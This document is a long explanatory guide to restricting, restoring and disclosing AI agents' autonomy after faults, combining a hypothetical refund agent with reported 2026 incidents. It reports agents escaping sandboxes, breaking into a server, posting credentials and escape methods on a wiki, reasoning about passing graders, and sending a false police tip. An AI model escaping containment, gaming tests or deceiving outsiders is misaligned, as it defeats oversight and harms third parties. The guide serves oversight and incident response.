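Under automatic expiry, forgetting the decision for half an hour costs the retailer as much on average as forgetting it for a full day under the other rules. The retailer should therefore keep the limit in place by default and set a review date. On that date, the named person must choose one of the four outcomes or extend the limit. An extension needs a written reason, a new date and a list of the evidence still missing. If the date passes without a decision, the alert goes to the person's manager every day until the decision is made. After two extensions, someone else should decide, because the first person may be avoiding the decision.

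The review should come sooner when the limit harms people. Waiting a week may be reasonable for refunds that workers can approve by hand, but a bank that has suspended its fraud-detection agent should review the decision every day. Staff burdened by a limit should also be able to request an early review.

If the owner makes the restriction permanent, the record should include the reason and who can consider a new request to lift it. The retailer might bar its agent from refunding gift cards because of fraud, then stop selling gift cards two years later. Without a recorded reason, the next manager would not know whether the rule was safe to remove.

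## Restoring autonomy in stages

An owner who decides to restore an agent's authority must also decide when, and how much at a time. Suppose the refund agent paid false claims on a Saturday, when the courier's records were blank, and by Wednesday the payment tool rejects any claim with a blank record. The support team wants to stop approving refunds by hand, but nobody has seen the new check work on live cases, and the agent may have other faults that nobody has looked for.

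### Return criteria

The team should write the criteria for restoring autonomy when it imposes the reduction, before complaints build up and make a quick restart attractive. The five criteria below cover most cases.

| Criterion | Good evidence for the refund agent | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody has explained the cause | In a test system, the agent pays false claims when the records are blank and stops when they are complete | The courier had an outage that weekend |
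| The team has tested the fix | The payment tool also rejects half-filled records and records with no date | The tool rejects the claims that engineers had in front of them when they wrote the check |
| The team has searched for similar cases | It has searched a year of refunds, and the work of the returns agent, which reads the same database | Nobody else has complained |
| Monitoring would catch a repeat | The team plants a payment on a blank record and times both the alert and the stop | The monitor is running |
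| Someone who gains nothing from a quick restart has approved it | The head of finance signs after reading the evidence | The support manager, whose budget pays for the reviews, signs |

A test of the monitoring has to continue after the alert, until the agent stops. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitors flagged the escape of 20 September within 15 minutes, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

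Finding a suitable approver is harder at a laboratory, where almost everyone senior has a stake in the next model. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the repairs after the July break-in went through the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own safety leaders, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the company's safety work. The committee is further from the pressure to restart, but it depends on what the company tells it. An approver who takes the blame for every failure and gets no credit for a good restart has the opposite bias and may never approve one. The review date helps because it forces a decision.

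If the cause stays unknown, the agent can't meet the first criterion and shouldn't get its full authority back.

The approver also needs a written argument for restoring autonomy. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this a goal it is working towards. For the refund agent, two pages would be enough to give the evidence for each criterion and name who checked it.

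### From replayed tasks to full authority

Meeting the criteria lets the agent begin its return. The numbers in the following plan are starting values for the refund agent.

| Stage | What the agent does | What it needs to move up | What sends it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed tasks | Decides past cases in a copy of the system with no live connections | It refuses every false claim from the incident and 200 altered versions of them | Any false payment reopens the investigation |
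| Read-only work | Reads live cases and records what it would do, while workers decide | Two days in which the team can explain every disagreement with the workers | Disagreements that nobody can explain |
| Approved actions | Proposes refunds, and a worker approves each one | 4,000 refunds without a repeat of the fault, and under 2% wrong for any reason | Over 10% wrong |
| Limited independent work | Pays up to $100 alone; workers approve the rest and recheck 5% of the small refunds | Three weeks with under 0.5% of the checked refunds wrong | Over 3.3% wrong |
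| Full authority | Pays up to $200 alone; workers still recheck a random 5% | | Over 0.9% wrong |

A repeat of the original fault, or an attempt to bypass a control, should suspend the agent at any stage. Other errors move it down one stage. Software can suspend the agent or move it down, but a person should approve each step up. The error thresholds for moving up are lower than those for moving down, so the agent doesn't switch back and forth between two stages.

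Each stage can expose faults that the earlier ones miss. Replayed cases contain only what customers wrote in the past. Read-only work adds new complaints, but no money moves, so it can't show what the agent does when the bank is slow to confirm a payment. The agent may also behave differently when a worker must approve every refund than when it issues refunds on its own.

Old test cases can be too easy for a new model. OpenAI found that its earlier models stopped and went back to the user when a sandbox blocked them, but the long-running model it paused this year often kept trying. A test that ends the first time the sandbox blocks the model would give both the same result. The retailer should let some replays run much longer than a normal case, and include some claims that have no right answer.

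The shortest live stage, read-only work, is also the most expensive. It costs up to $3,000 a day because workers decide every case, so two days cost about $6,000. Ten days of approved refunds cost $4,000, and three weeks of limited independent work cost about $1,600. If the agent kept working under approval during the investigation, it can skip the read-only stage and return to approved refunds after the replays.

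The retailer could also bring back four of its forty copies first. That would cut the worst-case loss from $8,000 an hour to $800, but the four copies together issue only 40 refunds a day and would need 100 days to reach 4,000. Running a few copies works well on the first day, when a gross error would show quickly, but is too slow for ruling out a rare fault.

Laboratories can use similar stages for a whole model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes using sandboxes during research, testing alignment and monitoring closely once staff use a model, and protecting against misuse and misalignment at scale once customers have it.

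### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the fault recurs in a fraction *p* of refunds, and each refund is independent of the others. The chance of *n* clean refunds in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the rate at which so long a clean streak would occur only 5% of the time. Solving

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that the failure rate is below 0.1%, the agent needs about 3,000 clean runs.

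| Clean runs required | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of passing for an agent that fails 1% of the time | The same, for an agent that fails 0.1% of the time | Time for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 61% | 95% | 3 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% | 74% | 18 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | Under 0.01% | 37% | 2.5 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Practically none | 5% | 7.5 days |

An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 61% chance of passing a probation that requires 50 clean runs. After passing, it would make about four wrong payments a day. If the team lets it try again after each failure without changing anything, it has a 94% chance of passing within three attempts. A failed probation should therefore lead to a repair or a lower limit, and after a repair the count should restart from zero.

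The right number of runs depends on what a failure costs. At $1 a review, the retailer can stop reviewing when the upper bound on the error rate falls below $1/(*c* × *L*), where *c* is the share of errors that reviewers catch and *L* the loss from each. This takes

*n* ≈ 3 × *c* × *L* / $1

clean refunds. If reviewers catch 75% of errors and each costs $200, that is 450 refunds, or just over a day. If a wrong payment also exposed a customer's bank details and cost $10,000 to put right, the retailer would need 22,500 clean refunds, or 56 days of reviews.

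The formula also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If reviewers catch 75% of repeats, the bound becomes 3/(0.75 × *n*), which is why the plan requires 4,000 apparently clean refunds to bring it down to 0.1%. If the reviewers caught only 13.6%, as the testers did in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, it would take about 22,000. The retailer should therefore measure the catch rate before the probation starts.

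Requiring a perfect record can also reject a good agent. An agent that fails once in 5,000 runs has only a 55% chance of completing 3,000 without a failure. A trial with at most four failures in 10,000 runs also shows that the rate is below 0.1%, and the same agent would pass it about 95% of the time, though it takes 25 days. Tolerating a few failures is sensible when they are small overpayments, but it would be reckless for an agent that deletes customer records, where a single repeat should end the probation.

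### Why real runs are rarely independent

The refund agent's fault appeared when the courier's database returned blank records. If that happens on one weekend in twenty, a 7.5-day probation will probably miss it, and 3,000 clean refunds will then be almost no evidence that the fix works. The team should count only the runs in which the agent faced the condition that caused the fault. It can create more of these runs by replaying cases with blank records inserted.

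Similar cases also arrive together, for example after a delivery van breaks down. If they come in groups of *m*, and *ρ* measures from 0 to 1 how alike the outcomes in a group are, then *n* runs are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent ones. With groups of 50 and a *ρ* of only 0.1, 3,000 refunds are worth about 510, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 0.6%. Spreading the probation over more weeks and more kinds of customer does more good than adding refunds from the same afternoon.

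Agents that can share information may all fail at once after a long clean period. On 10 July, one of OpenAI's agents found 14 working credentials for Hugging Face accounts and posted them on the agents' message board. A newly started agent's record might have looked harmless until then, but now every agent that read the board could use the credentials. A company should therefore test the agents together as well as one at a time, with the shared storage they will have in normal work.

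The length and difficulty of a task also matter. OpenAI found that agents using exceptionally large amounts of reasoning drove the July break-in, and that they were mostly stuck on tasks no OpenAI model had solved. Those tasks made up 22% of the test, so a random sample of 50 tasks would include about 11 of them. A team that picked only tasks with known solutions, because they are easier to check, might have watched thousands of clean runs and learned very little about how the agents behave when stuck.

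### Agents that suspect a test

Even a well-chosen test is weaker evidence if the agent suspects it is being tested. OpenAI found that in July its agents frequently reasoned about how to pass the evaluation's grader, and that some had read the published paper and code behind the evaluation.

Suppose, as a worst case, that an agent behaves well whenever it suspects a test, and that it suspects a test in 96% of runs. Only 120 of 3,000 clean runs would then be evidence about its normal behaviour, and the upper bound on its failure rate would be 2.5% instead of 0.1%. It would take 75,000 runs to get 3,000 without suspicion. The real situation is probably better, since a model can consider that it is in a test and still act as it would anywhere else. It could also be worse, because a model may suspect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

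An agent that suspects it is being tested can behave worse as well as better. In the July incidents, Claude's instructions described a simulated environment, but it then found evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic thinks the models may have interpreted this evidence in a way that let them keep believing in the simulation, and it was still investigating how far they knew the truth. An agent that attacks a system it believes is fake might leave a real one alone, so a failed test may exaggerate the danger, just as a clean one may hide it.

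The retailer can reduce the problem by relying more on real work than on invented complaints. It can also hide the approval gate from the agent. If the payment system replies "request received" whether or not a worker will check the refund, the agent can't tell a supervised payment from an unsupervised one. Developers who can read a model's reasoning should compare its failure rate when the reasoning shows signs of suspicion with its failure rate when it doesn't. If the rates differ, they should use the higher one.

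### OpenAI's restart in July

OpenAI resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July after a narrow fix. According to the technical report, the rebuilt server was online early on 6 July, though the company's shorter account lists the rebuild under 8 July. By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents had regained access to the public internet through a weakness the fix had not addressed. The table compares the restart with the five criteria.

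| Criterion | OpenAI's position on 7 July |
|---|---|
| Cause explained | It knew how agents had taken over the server, but did not yet understand what their message board and internet access meant |
| Fix tested | It had blocked the known route, and another one remained |
| Similar cases searched for | Staff had seen the message board in late May and again in late June, but the leaders handling the incident did not know how much it mattered |
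| Monitoring able to catch a repeat | The monitors that read models' reasoning did not cover these evaluations |
| Disinterested approval | The rules on who could approve a restart needed the clarification that OpenAI has since promised |

A security tool's alert on 27 June was a particularly good chance to prevent the break-in. Responders traced the activity to an evaluation whose agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several such signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

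On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed, which was somewhat reassuring. But three failed attempts couldn't establish that the server was safe, because a route that worked 63% of the time would still fail three times in a row about one time in twenty.

### The pause in August

After connecting its agents with the break-in on 20 July, OpenAI restored its research systems much more cautiously. It paused its frontier models wherever they could run code or use tools with a path to the internet, and at first it blocked all outgoing network access from the research environment involved. It then provided a more limited way to run code and reviewed each training run, evaluation or other job before letting it resume. Even lower-risk cyber evaluations needed their own approval.

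In August, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Fortune reported that this was the first time the company had paused any part of its development over safety concerns. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to the break-in. It had also concluded that its unreleased model Astra might pose a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its policy committed it to pausing development at that threshold. Committing in advance helps because nobody has to persuade the company to pause while a training run is waiting.

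OpenAI used the two weeks to strengthen its research environments, test them with simulated attacks and extend its monitoring to more work. When it published its account on 18 August, many Astra workloads had yet to move to more secure environments, and the largest planned training run remained on hold. Safety and alignment work moved first. That order makes sense because such work produces evidence for the later decisions, but the work shouldn't get lighter checks, since the break-in began in an evaluation that OpenAI ran to find out which safeguards its models needed.

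Clearing workloads one at a time limits the harm from a mistaken decision and lets reviewers base each decision on the tools and connections that the workload needs. But reviewers can easily miss a weakness in something that many workloads share. After the break-in, OpenAI cut most of the connections through which agents might reach the internet but kept some to services for logging, measurement and authentication. A reviewer could reasonably approve each workload while assuming that someone else had checked those services.

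### The pause in September

After the escape of 20 September, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models until 1 October.

OpenAI spent much of the pause on red-teaming, in which people or agents attack a system to find its weaknesses. It had teams of its own agents try to break out of the research environments. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost all of the remaining connected services, each of which gave limited internet access. They also escaped from sandboxes and found ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its systems for monitoring and stopping runs.

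Red-teaming can produce evidence much faster than waiting for clean runs. If an agent tries to escape in one ordinary run in 10,000, then 3,000 ordinary runs will probably contain no attempt, whereas every red-teaming run contains one. But the results depend on the attackers' skill, and a more capable model may later find a route they missed.

OpenAI's conclusion does not rule out such a route. The Tribune quotes the company as finding no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". An agent might still find a difficult route, or use an easy one without hiding it from the monitors. A visible escape is tolerable only if somebody then stops the run, and that step failed on 20 September.

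Moving training offline makes the restart depend less on finding every flaw. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes an "offline world" for training, in which agents use stored copies of web material. They can still practise browsing and running code, but not on live websites that change or require a login, so a model may first encounter some situations when people start to use it.

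OpenAI says it will keep the restriction on internet access during training until better safeguards justify wider access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company has not described those safeguards. Training therefore has no written condition for moving to the next stage. A usable criterion might require several red teams to fail to get out of the restricted environment in a set number of attempts before models in training can access a short list of websites.

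### Anthropic's resumption

Anthropic had paused evaluations for a different reason, after incidents in July that began when internet access was left open by mistake. It concluded that it had relied too heavily on that one setting being right. By 31 August, its cyber evaluations were running again under new conditions, internally and with outside partners.

For internal evaluations, Anthropic added a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape the environment and for unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, which makes it a fallback condition within a single run. Anthropic also moved its high-risk cyber evaluations to stronger sandboxes and searched the transcripts of recent internal evaluations. In those that used its own sandbox tools, it found no case in which a model had broken out to reach forbidden outside resources.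 It did find incorrect settings that models had exploited, though without compromising any outside system, and it was still fixing these when it published its account.

Outside partners that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards now have to follow similar rules. Evaluations have no internet access by default, and the partner checks this before each one. The partner first has the model try to escape, under close supervision and preferably inside another sandbox, and confirms that each task can be solved. In the prompt, the partner must tell the model not to use the internet, rather than that it has no access. That instruction still applies if a setting is wrong and the model does have access, when a false claim may lead it to doubt that anything it sees is real.

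Anthropic also restored training in stages after pausing its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments on unreleased models for several weeks. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments were still awaiting human review, and others were awaiting a better version of the classifier. Anthropic had followed a similar procedure after its April freeze.

Requiring manual review for the riskiest environments is a good use of scarce reviewers. But Anthropic's reviewers had sometimes dismissed real warnings, so the quality of these reviews matters as much as requiring them. In October the company restricted its internal evaluations again by suspending their live internet access.

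### What outsiders had not verified

Nearly all the evidence that these restarts were safe comes from the companies that wanted to restart. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the July break-in for METR and Redwood Research, covering events from 26 June to 13 July. Fortune describes a narrower request, for 7 to 13 July. Both periods end a week before OpenAI began to contain the incident, so the review couldn't assess the repairs or the decisions to resume work in August.

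Three weeks after OpenAI resumed training, The Straits Times reported that METR and Redwood Research had not verified the company's patches for the further weaknesses they had found. When Anthropic announced that its evaluations and most of its training were running again, METR's independent review was still only planned.

An outside check before a restart needn't take long. An evaluator could pick ten repairs at random and try to defeat them. If a tenth of the repairs were faulty, a sample of ten would have about a 65% chance of including at least one faulty repair, and a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance. The evaluator would have to draw the sample from the full list, since a company could otherwise leave out the repairs it doubted.

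### Whether the pauses were long enough

OpenAI presented its two-week pause as evidence that it was "pacing" development, and said the work had brought great cost and delay to its research. In August, Anthropic maintained that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report 12 days later that it had paused some training for several weeks. Axios also noted that neither company was stopping altogether.

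Some critics think the companies used the time on the wrong problem. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI treats the July break-in as a mostly prosaic failure when it was something deeper, and that its report omits almost all of the models' reasoning. On this view, a longer pause spent patching servers would not help much, because the next model would look for another way out. Besides patching servers, OpenAI is changing how it trains its models, and it delayed its largest run to wait for more evidence of alignment. But the two-week pause ended without any published measure of how much the models' behaviour had improved.

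The September findings are the best evidence that OpenAI resumed training too early in August. It had kept the connected services after the July break-in, so at least some of the weaknesses its red team found were probably already there in August. An equally thorough search then might have found them before another agent got out. The October restart was better justified because OpenAI had done such a search and removed live internet access.

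A company can estimate whether such a search has gone on long enough by having two teams look for flaws separately. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and the other finds 15, including 10 that the first team also found. The second team found half of the flaws the first team found, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain, and the company should keep looking. The estimate will be too low if both teams use the same model, because they will tend to find the same flaws.

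## Telling people, keeping records and meeting legal duties

Reducing an agent's autonomy creates work and delays for people who had no part in the decision. If the retailer makes workers approve every refund, its support staff have more to check, and some customers wait longer for their money. The returns agent may have the same fault without its team knowing. The retailer should send all these people a notice as soon as the limit is in place, and correct the notice when investigators learn more.

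### The reduction notice

Suppose the retailer discovers on a Saturday afternoon that its refund agent has been paying false claims. It might send staff the following notice.

| Question | Notice for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| What changed? | The refund agent can no longer pay anyone on its own. A worker must approve every refund. |
| Why? | The agent paid at least 12 claims for parcels that had arrived. The courier's records for those orders were blank. We don't yet know whether that was the only cause. |
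| Since when? | Saturday 7 November, 2:40 p.m. The earliest false payment we have found was at 9:15 a.m. |
| Who decided? | The duty manager in customer support. The head of finance will decide when to lift the limit. |
| Which work does it affect? | All refunds, which may take up to a day longer. The agent still answers delivery questions. The returns agent reads the same records, so its payments need approval too. |
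| When is the next review? | Monday 9 November, 10 a.m., using the attached return criteria. |
| How can I object? | Call the duty desk. Someone who did not make this decision will reply within one working day, or within two hours if a customer urgently needs the money. The limit stays in place meanwhile. |

The reason given in the notice should separate what the team knows from what it suspects. If the team presented the courier as the known cause, but the real cause was an edited instruction, staff would spend the weekend checking the wrong cases. The notice also needs to include both when the fault began and when the agent's autonomy was reduced. The fault began hours before the reduction, and anyone searching for other false payments has to start from when it began.

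Customers need only a short message saying that a person is checking their refund, that it may take a day longer, and that they can call if they need the money sooner. The retailer shouldn't tell them that the agent paid claims with blank records, because fraudsters could exploit the weakness until engineers fix it.

When the limit ends, everyone who received the first notice should get a second one. Otherwise some workers may keep checking refunds for weeks, and others may stop too soon because of a rumour that the limit is over.

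### Who needs to know

| Recipient | What they need | When |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff who use the agent | The full notice, and what to do with half-finished cases | Before they approve their first refund |
| Customers with open claims | The likely delay, and how to ask for a faster decision | When the delay begins |
| Owners of connected systems, such as the bank and the courier | What the agent did in their system, at what times, and what to check | The same day |
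| People the agent has harmed | What happened, what it means for them, and how the retailer will put it right | Within one working day of confirming that the agent harmed them |
| Suppliers of the model and tools | The version, the times and a few examples | The same day, if their product may be at fault |
| Regulators | The facts that the law requires | By the legal deadline |

The first calls should go to people who can still limit the harm. A bank may be able to stop a payment made an hour ago but probably not one made last week. The model's vendor can check whether other customers have reported the same fault, and it doesn't need the names of the retailer's customers to do so.

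### What Belo was told when it lost access

In April 2026, Anthropic suddenly suspended more than 60 Claude accounts at Belo, a fintech company, over suspected misuse. Belo's experience is useful to anyone writing a notice or an appeal procedure, but it isn't evidence about how to restrict an agent, because Anthropic was acting against a customer.

In an email reproduced by Financial Express, Anthropic told Belo that automated systems had detected many signs of policy violations, that its staff had reviewed them, and that Belo could appeal by filling out a form. Anthropic did not name the policy. Belo's chief technology officer, Pato Molina, complained on X that he had no idea which rule Belo had broken. Anthropic restored the accounts after more than 15 hours, and Molina said the suspension was apparently a false positive.

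Because Anthropic gave no specific reason, Belo could only deny everything. Anthropic may have had grounds for saying little, since a real attacker could use details of how it detects misuse. But a company can name the kind of violation it suspects, such as fraud or malware, without explaining how it found signs of it.

Anthropic's staff reviewed the automated finding before they sent the email, and if Molina is right, they confirmed a mistake. An appeal to the same people with the same evidence could easily fail in the same way. The retailer should give objections to someone new and let the person objecting add facts that the first reviewer didn't have. A form is good enough if somebody has to answer it by a stated time. Belo's accounts came back after Molina's posts attracted attention, so the case doesn't show whether the form would have worked without the posts.

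Belo's employees also lost their workflows, integrations and past conversations. The company had access to Google's Gemini, but Molina said switching would have meant giving up the conversation history and the processes built around Claude. The retailer's refund agent could stop in the same way if its vendor suspended the account, so the retailer should keep the refund policy, the agent's instructions and a list of open cases outside the vendor's system.

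### The wiki posts that OpenAI did not disclose

Belo at least knew that something had happened, but in another case this year, the public learned from outsiders what a company's agents had done. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes a report by the Nightingale researchers, who found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DseWiki. This German wiki for programmers had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents used the wiki to share answers to evaluation tasks and ways to escape their sandboxes.

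The first post went up on 24 May. In June a moderator began deleting the pages, and the agents made backups. Visitors from OpenAI's network appeared on 21 June, and the posts stopped the next day. Nightingale inferred that OpenAI's employees had probably discovered the agents and shut them down. OpenAI publicly acknowledged the episode on 5 September, 76 days after those first visits and one day after Nightingale and Reuters published their findings.

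*OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. After the Hugging Face break-in, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, wrote that the company had refused to answer.

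OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended, as a research question to discuss in technical publications. The Hugging Face break-in affected the security of two companies, so OpenAI handled it as a security incident and disclosed it quickly. It also argued that the industry has no standard for reporting misalignment. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes the company as saying it was "past time for us to define standards".

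A company can reasonably use the distinction between research and security to decide how urgently to respond, but it is a poor way to decide whom to tell. It depends on how the company classifies the event and ignores what happened to other people. The wiki's moderator had to clean up thousands of posts whichever category they belonged to. A better rule is that if an agent has changed or damaged anything on a system the company doesn't own, or taken anything from it, the company tells the owner.

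OpenAI could have published a short warning without describing the escape methods. Private messages would not have been enough, because the agents also posted on several other sites and anyone running a quiet public wiki had reason to look for similar accounts.

In September, OpenAI promised that within weeks it would publish a framework for reporting misalignment incidents. Tyler Johnston of the watchdog group the Midas Project told Nolan that voluntary disclosure has limits and that lawmakers should expand the existing laws. The wiki case supports him, because OpenAI was free to decide that it didn't need announcing.

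### The delay in telling Philadelphia police

Claude Haiku 4.5 sent its false tip to a Philadelphia police website for unsolved murders. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, the model posed as someone who might have information about a case. It submitted the tip on 18 July during an automated test on randomly selected websites. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, stopped the test and informed the police on 7 October.

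TechRadar's *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder* quotes the Philadelphia police calling the two-month delay "unacceptable". They pointed out that unsolved cases involve grieving families and investigators trying to find answers. FOX 29's *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder* reports that the police met Anthropic the day after hearing from it and brought in the city's law department.

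The police heard after 81 days, 72 of which passed before Anthropic noticed the tip. Better monitoring would have shortened those 72 days. The other nine were within Anthropic's control and are harder to excuse. The company may have wanted to check the facts and search for similar cases, but it could have sent the police the time and text of the tip on the day it noticed the tip, and the rest later. After its July review, it had contacted the affected organisations within three days of identifying the incidents.

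A spam filter had caught the tip, so no investigator acted on it, but Anthropic could not have counted on that filter to prevent harm. If the tip had reached a detective, each day of delay could have meant more time spent on an invented lead. A company should record when it discovers an effect on an outsider and when it tells them, and set a limit on the time between the two. One working day is usually enough for a first message.

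### What to tell the agent

The agent needs some of this information too. If the refund agent isn't told that a worker must approve its payments, it may promise a customer that the money is on its way. It may also treat a refused payment as a technical fault and look for another way to make it.

Anthropic's advice to outside evaluators, to state limits as instructions and not as claims about the environment, also suits the refund agent. The retailer should write "Do not send payments" instead of "You have no access to the payment system", in case engineers have missed a credential. Anthropic also wants prompts to specify which targets, actions and connections are allowed. The retailer's message could be:

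> Do not send payments. Prepare each refund and put it in the approval queue. If a system rejects a request, stop work on that case and pass it to a worker. Do not look for another way to pay. Tell customers that a person will check their claim, and do not promise a date. We are making this change because some recent refunds were wrong.

The policy engine should block payments whether or not the agent follows the message. If the team suspects that the agent has evaded controls or lied, the message should leave out details of the investigation, such as which logs people are reading. The retailer can hide the approval gate during a later probation, as long as it doesn't falsely tell the agent that nobody is checking. When the reduction ends, someone has to remove the message from the agent's instructions and any saved notes, or the agent may keep refusing to make payments.

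Telling the agent why its autonomy was reduced fits Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave. In it, Anthropic promises to explain its reasoning, tell Claude what it needs to know about its situation, and develop ways for Claude to flag disagreement. Anthropic also says it will "aim to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases". In return, it asks Claude not to resist a pause by lying, sabotage or escape, though Claude may object openly.

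Anthropic acknowledges that it may impose limits it would regret if it could verify that Claude was trustworthy. It expects to extend autonomy as research and better tools make Claude's judgement easier to check, but it gives no thresholds or dates. That expectation concerns Claude models in general, so a retailer whose Claude-based agent has just paid false claims can't use it as a reason to restore that agent's authority. The retailer still needs its own criteria for doing so.

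Neither the constitution nor Anthropic's advice to evaluators shows that telling an agent about a reduction in its autonomy changes its behaviour. The constitution sets out intentions and contains no measurements of this effect. The advice rests partly on Anthropic's unconfirmed suspicion that a false claim about internet access misled Claude in the July incidents. Even if the suspicion is correct, giving an agent a false description of a test is different from truthfully telling it about a new limit.

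The retailer can run its own test by replaying old cases with and without the message and counting how often the agent tries to pay. If the message cut such attempts from 2% of cases to 1%, the retailer would need about 2,300 cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Keeping the record

Besides the saved logs, the company needs a record of what people decided and what they knew at the time. For the refund agent, it should include:

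- the time when someone first suspected a fault, and the time when the team confirmed it;
- each change to the agent's authority, with the reason and the person who approved it;
- every notice, with its recipients and the time they received it;
- objections, the replies, and any change that followed;
- the return criteria as the team first wrote them, any later edits, and the evidence for each one.

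People should make these entries as events happen and correct mistakes by adding a new entry, leaving the old one visible. A record written a month later tends to make early decisions look better informed than they were.

The time of discovery matters especially because legal deadlines often run from it. Nolan reports that the European Commission confirmed receiving a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when it arrived. OpenAI didn't say in its public statement when it had learned of the posts, so outsiders can't judge whether it reported them promptly.

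Under the EU AI Act, users of high-risk systems will have to keep the system's logs for at least six months. That may be too short to investigate rare faults. In August, Anthropic found an incident from January, and a company that deleted its logs after six months could have lost the evidence. The retailer might keep logs for a year and the decision record for as long as any version of the agent can make payments, subject to privacy rules on customers' data. Staff also need a way to stop automatic deletion quickly. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that fifteen US states demanded that evidence be preserved after the Hugging Face break-in.

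### The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

Most of the EU AI Act's detailed duties to stop, correct and report faulty systems apply only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, law enforcement or access to essential services. The refund agent is probably not high-risk, but an agent that the retailer used to screen job applicants would be. Under the Act, a company that uses a high-risk system is a deployer, and the company that supplies it is a provider.

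| Duty | Who must do it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend use if the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and tell the supplier and the authority | Deployer | Without undue delay |
| Report a serious incident to the provider first, then to any importer or distributor and the authority | Deployer | Immediately |
| Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the Act, and tell distributors and deployers | Provider | Immediately |
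| Report a serious incident to the authority | Provider | As soon as a link to the system is reasonably likely, and within 15 days at most; 10 days after a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Tell the authority before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause | Provider | Before the change |

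The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A deployer must suspend the system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk, even without proof of harm. If the deployer can't reach the provider after a serious incident, it takes on the reporting duties itself. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the duty to monitor the system by following their sector's governance rules.

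The European Commission's *Article 20* covers correction by the provider, who must also investigate the cause of a risk with the deployer who reported it. Correcting the agent could conflict with the rule against altering evidence. If the hiring agent rejects every applicant over 50, its provider must correct it immediately, but new instructions could make the original fault impossible to reproduce. The provider can disable the agent, save a copy of it, inform the authority and then make the repair. The law requires the provider to inform the authority of such a change, but not to wait for permission.

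Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the reporting deadlines can run from the day the deployer becomes aware of the incident. If the retailer learns of a serious incident on Monday and tells the provider on Friday, the provider may have only 11 of its 15 days left. The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later, so an unfinished investigation does not justify missing the deadline. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

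EU lawmakers postponed many of these duties in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. The duties to suspend and correct systems start on these dates.

Article 73, the reporting article, probably has little practical effect before December 2027. It belongs to the Act's ninth chapter, which became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* places the postponed rules in Sections 1 to 3 of the third chapter, and those sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The Commission had not published its final guidance on Article 73 when the Forum wrote its summary.

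Other laws may already apply to the refund agent. If it emails a customer's address to a stranger, for instance, EU data protection law generally requires the retailer to tell the data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

### EU rules for the laboratories

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, and the postponement didn't change them. Article 55 of the Act requires them to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds reporting deadlines. According to The Next Web, these are five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

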